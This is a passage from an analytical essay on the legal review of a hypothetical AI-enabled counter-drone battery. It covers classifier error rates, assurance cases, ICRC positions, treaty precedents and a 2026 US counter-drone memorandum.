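The reviewer then asks whether the crew can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. Most of the evidence about the classifier is relevant here, but recognising drones is only part of the task. A television broadcaster's drone is normally a civilian object, so the classifier could correctly label it as a drone and the attack could still be unlawful. The crew has to use other information, such as the drone's course and any intelligence warnings, to judge whether it is hostile.

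The fourth question is whether the weapon's effects can stay within legal limits. For the battery, this covers falling debris, interceptors that miss, and damage near the civil approach. The reviewer also considers the proportionality rule, which forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders mostly apply this rule attack by attack, but a reviewer can sometimes see a problem in advance. For example, a warhead with a 300-metre blast radius would be hard to use lawfully above a terminal, however well the crew aimed it.

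The ICRC's guide lists the accuracy and failure rate of a weapon's targeting mechanism among the facts to examine. It also covers environmental damage and the principles of humanity, and says the reviewer should have the power to order tests. A learned component therefore does not require a new legal test, but its failure rate is much harder to establish.

### Assurance cases

A weapons programme might give its lawyer 2,000 pages of test logs, fault trees and security reports. An assurance case organises this material into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. One branch of the battery's case might look like this:

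- **Claim:** In clear daylight, the classifier labels no more than 1 in 200 crewed aircraft as drones.
- **Evidence:** It mislabelled 6 of 3,000 independently recorded aircraft.
- **Argument:** The recordings match the airfield's traffic, so the error rate should be similar there.
- **Stated doubt:** Few of the recordings show helicopters head-on.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the UK's defence laboratory, call such doubts "defeaters". Some defeaters, such as a later test with 50 errors, are reasons to think the claim is false. Others, such as the shortage of head-on helicopters, weaken the support for the claim without showing that it is false. The engineers have to answer each doubt, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt for the official who accepts the risk. For a lawyer, the doubts may be the most useful part of the document, because each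 one is a possible reason to limit the weapon's use.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. The developers first work out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, then turn that into measurable requirements. The remaining stages cover the data, the training, independent checks of the trained model, and its integration into the system. Each stage adds to the argument, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

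The second stage is especially useful for legal review. In one of the method's examples, a self-driving car must identify pedestrians near a crossing. The developers turn this into a requirement that the box the software draws around a pedestrian be no more than 10% too large in any dimension. At the battery, "do not attack civil aircraft" could become a maximum error rate for each of helicopters, light aircraft and airliners in stated light and weather. The method is mainly for models that stop learning before use, like the battery's classifier, and it relies on someone else to set the acceptable level of risk.

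The 2025 US framework by Kapusta and colleagues, from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, covers the whole system. Its top claim is that the system will achieve its purpose within a defined scope, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. The programme first plans what it must show and who must accept the case, then gathers evidence and fixes problems until they accept it. It reassesses the system after major changes. The framework combines safety, security and legal evidence, which specialists often assess separately. For example, a safety board might approve the battery's motors and a security team might approve its network, while neither checks whether a painted pattern fools the classifier.

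The framework is a proposal and sets no required error rate. Preparing an assurance case can also become a way to defend a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was already safe. The battery's programme could reduce this risk by paying an independent team to find doubts about the case and giving the lawyer its unedited list.

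### A review file for the battery

In this invented example, crewed aircraft account for 900 of the 9,900 harmless tracks near the airfield each month. The lawyer needs the classifier's error rate on those aircraft, because the overall error rate of 1% mostly reflects mistakes about birds.

| Evidence | Legal question | Finding | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead drawings and material tests | Does a rule ban it, or would it cause unnecessary suffering? | Steel fragments, for use against drones only | The supplier could change the material |
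| Hazard analysis | Can the crew direct it at a lawful target? | The crew had no line to the control tower, so engineers added one | Analysts may have missed other gaps |
| Statistical tests | Can the crew direct it at a lawful target? | The classifier labelled 6 of 3,000 crewed aircraft as drones | Only 40 of the tracks showed a helicopter against a low sun |
| Attack experiments | Can the crew still direct it when an enemy interferes? | Painted patterns hid some drones, but none made an aircraft look like a drone | Testers tried only twelve patterns |
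| Security assessment | Can its effects stay within limits? | A red team deleted the no-fire sector, so fire control now accepts only signed changes | Nobody has repeated the attack since the repair |
| Safeguard trials | Can its effects stay within limits? | In 60 launches, no debris travelled more than 300 metres | Up to 5% of launches could still exceed that distance |
| Near-miss records | Does expected use include problems that tests missed? | A similar battery had two near misses, both during shift changes | The records cover only one year |
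| Audit | Can the reviewer rely on the file? | The test results and monitoring plan exist | Auditors did not watch crews at work |

Six errors in 3,000 is 0.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.07% to 0.44%. Fire control refuses to engage objects that are high, fast or inside the no-fire sector, which leaves 45 of the 900 aircraft exposed each month. If the battery stayed on all month and its operator missed 10% of false labels, the expected number of wrongful approvals would be:

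45 × 0.002 × 0.10 = 0.009 a month, or about one in nine years

Now suppose the crew switches on the launch circuit only during alerts, which total 20 hours in a 720-hour month. Only about 1.25 exposed aircraft would pass during those hours. Operators are busier in an attack, so the calculation uses the 63% miss rate for twelve simultaneous tracks:

1.25 × 0.002 × 0.63 ≈ 0.0016 a month, or about one in 53 years

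The switch reduces the expected number of wrongful approvals roughly sixfold, even though the operator misses far more errors under attack. But this assumes the classifier's error rate on the exposed aircraft is also 0.2%. One of the six errors came from the 40 tracks of helicopters against a low sun, a rate of 2.5%. With so few tracks, the true rate could be below 0.1% or above 10%. At 2.5%, the expected number rises to about one wrongful approval every four years.

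The lawyer could therefore approve the battery for twelve months on these conditions:

- The operator approves every launch, except during a mass attack.
- During a mass attack, the crew may use the supervised mode for up to five minutes and four launches, but only after the control tower confirms that no civil aircraft is nearby. They may not use it in low sun.
- The crew powers the launch circuit only during an alert.
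- The crew does not fire at people, or at drones it has no reason to consider hostile.
- The programme tests at least 300 more helicopters in low sun before the approval expires.
- The programme returns for review if the classifier labels more than five crewed aircraft as drones in a month. With an average of 1.8, chance alone would cause this in about one month in a hundred.

The ICRC recommends writing such conditions into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. That matters because an operator is unlikely to read a legal opinion during an attack. Where possible, engineers should also build the limits into fire control, so that the battery leaves the supervised mode after five minutes even if the crew forgets to switch it.

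### When a malfunction breaks the law

Suppose an interceptor's steering jams and it hits an air ambulance. One view is that this cannot break the rule against attacking civilians, because nobody directed an attack at them. That argument is sound but limited. If nobody could reasonably have known about the fault, there may be no violation at all.

Commanders must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and they can break that rule without meaning to hit civilians. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft bombed a residential neighbourhood in Mekele, Ethiopia, and hit a school. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted in 2004 that Eritrea had been aiming at the airport, but still held Eritrea liable because it had not taken all feasible precautions.

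In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC says users must consider the risk of error and malfunction before activating an autonomous weapon. Under that approach, the legal position after the accident would depend heavily on the battery's records. The commander probably acted reasonably if the steering had never jammed in 3,000 launches, but launching near a helicopter route would be very hard to defend if maintenance logs showed six jams in the past month. Convicting an individual of a war crime generally requires proof of intent or knowledge, so a state can be liable for an attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

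A classifier error is closer to the second case than it may seem, because the programme has measured the error rate and further errors are therefore foreseeable. The legal question is whether it was reasonable to accept that rate given the precautions in place.

### Error rates and indiscriminate weapons

International law prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, but it does not state how often a weapon may miss or select the wrong target. However, states have agreed numerical reliability limits for some landmines. The Technical Annex to Amended Protocol II (1996) of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up feature that disables it, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work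 as a mine after 120 days.

If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in up to 1% of the mines that do not destroy themselves:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

Cold weather or a bad batch of electronics could disable both mechanisms, so testers would have to measure the combined failure rate too. By the 3/n rule, they would need to test about 3,000 mines without a failure. The treaty specifies neither a confidence level nor test conditions, and the conditions can matter a lot. The Israeli bomblets failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as in tests.

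The mine limits are a useful precedent for putting a failure rate into a binding treaty. But they are a poor model for the battery's classifier because they concern how long a mine stays dangerous, not whom it harms, and a mine that works perfectly can kill a child on its first day. Most states later concluded that such limits were insufficient and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

A single limit for all AI-enabled weapons would not work well either. With an error rate of 0.2%, the battery would mislabel about two crewed aircraft a month at this airfield and almost none on a ship far from air routes. At the other extreme, if the classifier labelled 95% of drones and 95% of crewed aircraft as drones, the label would carry no information, and using it to choose targets would be close to choosing them at random. Between those extremes, the reviewer needs to estimate how many civilian aircraft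 the whole system, including its safeguards, would attack in expected use.

The ICRC takes a stricter view of autonomous weapons, arguing that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output. It is especially concerned about machine learning that changes a weapon's behaviour after activation. The battery's classifier does not change during use, but nobody can fully explain why it gives a particular label, so the ICRC's view, taken literally, could prohibit the supervised mode.

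Armies already rely on statistical prediction. An artillery officer cannot say exactly where the next shell will land, but knows from testing how widely shells scatter. This comparison supports using a classifier in conditions that testers have sampled well. It is weaker in other conditions, because no theory predicts a classifier's errors there as physics predicts a shell's scatter at a new range. In its recommendation for a treaty, the ICRC asks for prediction with "a reasonable degree of certainty", which seems a better test than a full explanation of every label.

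### Comparison with human performance

One way to set an acceptable error rate is to compare the machine with people. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that developers of medical software consider how well human experts do the same task. For weapons, the argument is that civilians would die as a result of rejecting a classifier that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers.

This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but beating the average soldier is not enough. Suppose operators working alone mistake 10% of harmless objects for drones, while the classifier mistakes 1%. If nearly all the operators' errors involve birds and half of the classifier's involve helicopters, the classifier could endanger more people. Averages also don't show the repeated errors Scharre warned about, since every battery with the same classifier could misidentify the same helicopter.

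The ICRC says the rules on precautions may require a commander to use a feasible alternative that would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene. The reviewer should therefore compare the battery's supervised mode with the realistic alternatives, including the same classifier with an operator who approves each launch. Requiring approval for each launch may be better against a single drone but worse against an attack by twelve.

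### Weapons law and the law on each attack

Lawyers distinguish between a weapon that is unlawful by nature and an unlawful attack with a lawful weapon. On a common view, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if nobody could direct it at a military objective in any realistic setting. Few AI-enabled weapons would be indiscriminate under this test, because almost any of them could be used lawfully against warships at sea with no civilian vessels nearby. Judging whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular attack would then fall mainly to the commander.

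The ICRC sets a higher standard, requiring that an autonomous weapon be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances. If the armed force expects to use the battery in winter fog, and the classifier cannot recognise aircraft in fog, the battery would fail this standard. The reviewer could still approve it for clear weather, because once its use in fog is prohibited, fog is no longer one of its normal or expected circumstances.

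Part of the disagreement comes from the different meanings of "predictability". In a 2020 study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Arthur Holland Michel distinguished three: consistent technical performance, the ability to anticipate a system's specific actions, and the ability to anticipate the effects of using it. Testers can measure the classifier's consistency before the battery reaches the airfield, but anticipating the effects of using it there also requires information that only the commander has, such as whether an air ambulance is due that night.

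The reviewer should set the conditions in which the weapon is predictable enough, and the commander should check that each attack meets them. Autonomy moves more of the work to the reviewer. When an operator approves each launch, someone can still notice a helicopter at the last minute. Before switching on the supervised mode, the commander has to judge every launch that might follow, which requires good evidence about the classifier.

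The UN experts' 2026 draft included a ban on using weapons whose effects are unpredictable and a requirement that target selection be predictable and reliable. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep both provisions. Keeping both makes sense because the ban is hard to apply if nobody has tested the weapon beforehand.

### Enemy deception as part of expected use

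Spoofing falls within the "normal or expected use" of a counter-drone weapon, because enemy interference is a normal part of war and anyone buying such a weapon should expect it. The exception for misuse exists because a state cannot foresee everything its own soldiers might do wrong. A developer might argue that spoofing is different because the enemy causes it and is responsible for the result. An enemy who tricks the battery into shooting down an airliner may have committed a serious crime, but the interference could still have been foreseen.

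The ICRC agrees that users must take account of spoofing, tampering and other countermeasures. It compares them to users of a satellite-guided bomb, who need to know what happens when the enemy sends false navigation signals.

Deciding which enemy methods to consider is harder, because no reviewer can cover every one an enemy might invent. A workable rule is to include any method that researchers have published, that intelligence agencies attribute to a likely enemy, or that the programme's own red team has found. For the battery, that covers false satellite signals and drones that broadcast a civil identity. An unknown software flaw would fall outside the first review. Once someone finds it, the reviewer should treat it as new evidence and consider whether the approval still holds.

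### Which model changes need a new review

According to the ICRC, a weapon must be reviewed again when machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets, which could include almost any retraining. If engineers retrain the battery's classifier every two weeks, full reviews would number 26 a year, and lawyers would probably start approving them without reading them.

A better approach is to agree in advance how much checking each kind of change needs.

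| Change | Effect on target selection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New menu colours that do not affect labels or warnings | Very unlikely | Record the change |
| Retraining on more pictures of the same kinds of object | Possible | Repeat the tests, then hold a short review if the results meet every agreed limit and a full review if not |
| Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 | Certain | Repeat the classifier and crew tests, then hold a full review |
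| A new camera | Likely | Retest in all approved conditions, then hold a full review |
| A move to another airport | Possible, because the traffic differs | Test on local traffic and review the conditions |
| A new type of target | Intended | Hold a full review |
| Learning during missions | Unpredictable | Refuse approval unless the learning cannot affect target selection |

Medical regulation offers a precedent. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This suits retraining because the regulator examines the tests before anyone knows the results. For the battery, the agreed limits should include separate error rates for helicopters and light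 aircraft, so that an improvement on birds cannot mask worse performance on either.

### Obstacles and proposed remedies

Few states are known to conduct reviews. In 2006 the ICRC listed only six that had shared the documents setting up their procedures: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Britain and France said they conducted reviews but had not shared their instructions. More states have set up procedures since, but states with procedures still appear to be a minority of the protocol's parties.

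Secrecy makes the quality of reviews hard to judge. Parties to the protocol must tell each other about their procedures if asked, but they need not publish their findings. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a state's reviewers have ever rejected a weapon. States could share more without exposing weaknesses, for example by publishing the questions they ask about learned components and the types of tests they require.

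Reviewers also need technical help. A lawyer working alone may not realise that 3,000 frames from 30 flights provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. Four of the six states in the ICRC's list used committees, while Australia and the United States gave the decision to a single official who could consult experts. A committee brings more knowledge, but access to a statistician probably matters more than whether a committee or an official makes the decision.

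When a state buys a weapon, much of the evidence belongs to the manufacturer, which may regard its training data and failure records as trade secrets. The ICRC advises states to obtain all the relevant information before the purchase, when the buyer has the most bargaining power. A contract for the battery could require the manufacturer to hand over its test results, disclose known failures, and let government testers run the classifier on data the manufacturer has not seen, even if the training pictures stay secret.

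Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, recommended in 2017 that states begin reviews early, train military lawyers in the technology, and teach engineers the relevant law. In a 2023 article, Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders argued that weapons reviews can address many of the concerns about autonomous weapons. They thought reviewers should also consider targeting rules when a weapon performs tasks those rules govern. This idea fits the battery well because the classifier helps verify targets in the supervised mode.

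The ICRC supports stronger reviews but thinks they cannot replace a treaty, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires. Its proposed treaty would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. That would probably rule out the battery's supervised mode whenever civil aircraft are nearby. The condition about the control tower already does this, but a reviewer in another country could read the same law and leave that condition out.

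### The 2026 counter-drone memorandum

The US memorandum on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed on 28 September tests how quickly a state can review such weapons. It sets the 10-day target for legal reviews, restricts repeat safety reviews and requires the armed services to share completed legal reviews. The memorandum followed a December 2025 policy that replaced about ten older memoranda and gave commanders more discretion to stop drones over bases in the United States, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*.

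The main argument for the memorandum is that slow approval also endangers people. A spokesperson for the coordinating task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. Drones have repeatedly flown over US bases without permission, and a battery can't protect those bases while it sits in a warehouse. Sharing reviews also makes sense. If Army lawyers have already established that the interceptor's fragments show up on X-rays, Navy lawyers don't need to check again.

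The memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety, and it leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, according to the department's announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The 10 days begin only when the necessary information arrives, so a programme with an incomplete file should not be able to force a decision.

The main objection to the 10-day deadline is that it is too short to gather missing evidence. If 900 crewed aircraft pass the battery each month, testers there could record about 300 in 10 days. Even if the classifier made no mistakes on them, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1 in 100. The deadline is therefore reasonable only if "necessary information" includes adequate tests and the lawyer can declare a file incomplete. If the programme office decides what is necessary, the lawyer may have to choose between approving a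 file with too little evidence and defending a refusal.

The rules for counter-drone systems give officials an incentive to approve requests. Anyone who denies a request to use a system must send a written explanation to the task force. If an authority does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version dated 5 November tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The published accounts describe no equivalent report when an official approves a system despite serious doubts. Requiring a short statement of remaining doubts with every approval would correct this imbalance and add little work.

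The corrected version also has the services send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser, instead of through a deputy general counsel as before. This could make the reviews more consistent, since one office would see them all. But the task force's job is to get counter-drone systems into use, so its adviser should not be able to alter or hold back an unfavourable review.

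Reusing evidence is riskiest for a learned component. ExecutiveGov reports that approvers must use existing documentation when another part of the government has already cleared a component, configuration, use or test result for commanders facing the same threat. But two airfields can face the same type of drone and have very different civil traffic. A test at a desert base with no helicopters would be good evidence about the interceptor's motor and warhead, but almost none about the classifier's errors on air ambulances. The reviewer should accept the existing documentation for the hardware and ask for local tests of the classifier.

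A 10-day review of the battery could work well if the programme had already built its assurance case, tested the classifier on local aircraft and agreed the limits with the lawyer. A first review of a new weapon that uses machine learning would probably need longer. If drones were already attacking the base, the department could issue an interim approval that requires an operator to confirm each launch and withholds the supervised mode until the tests are complete.
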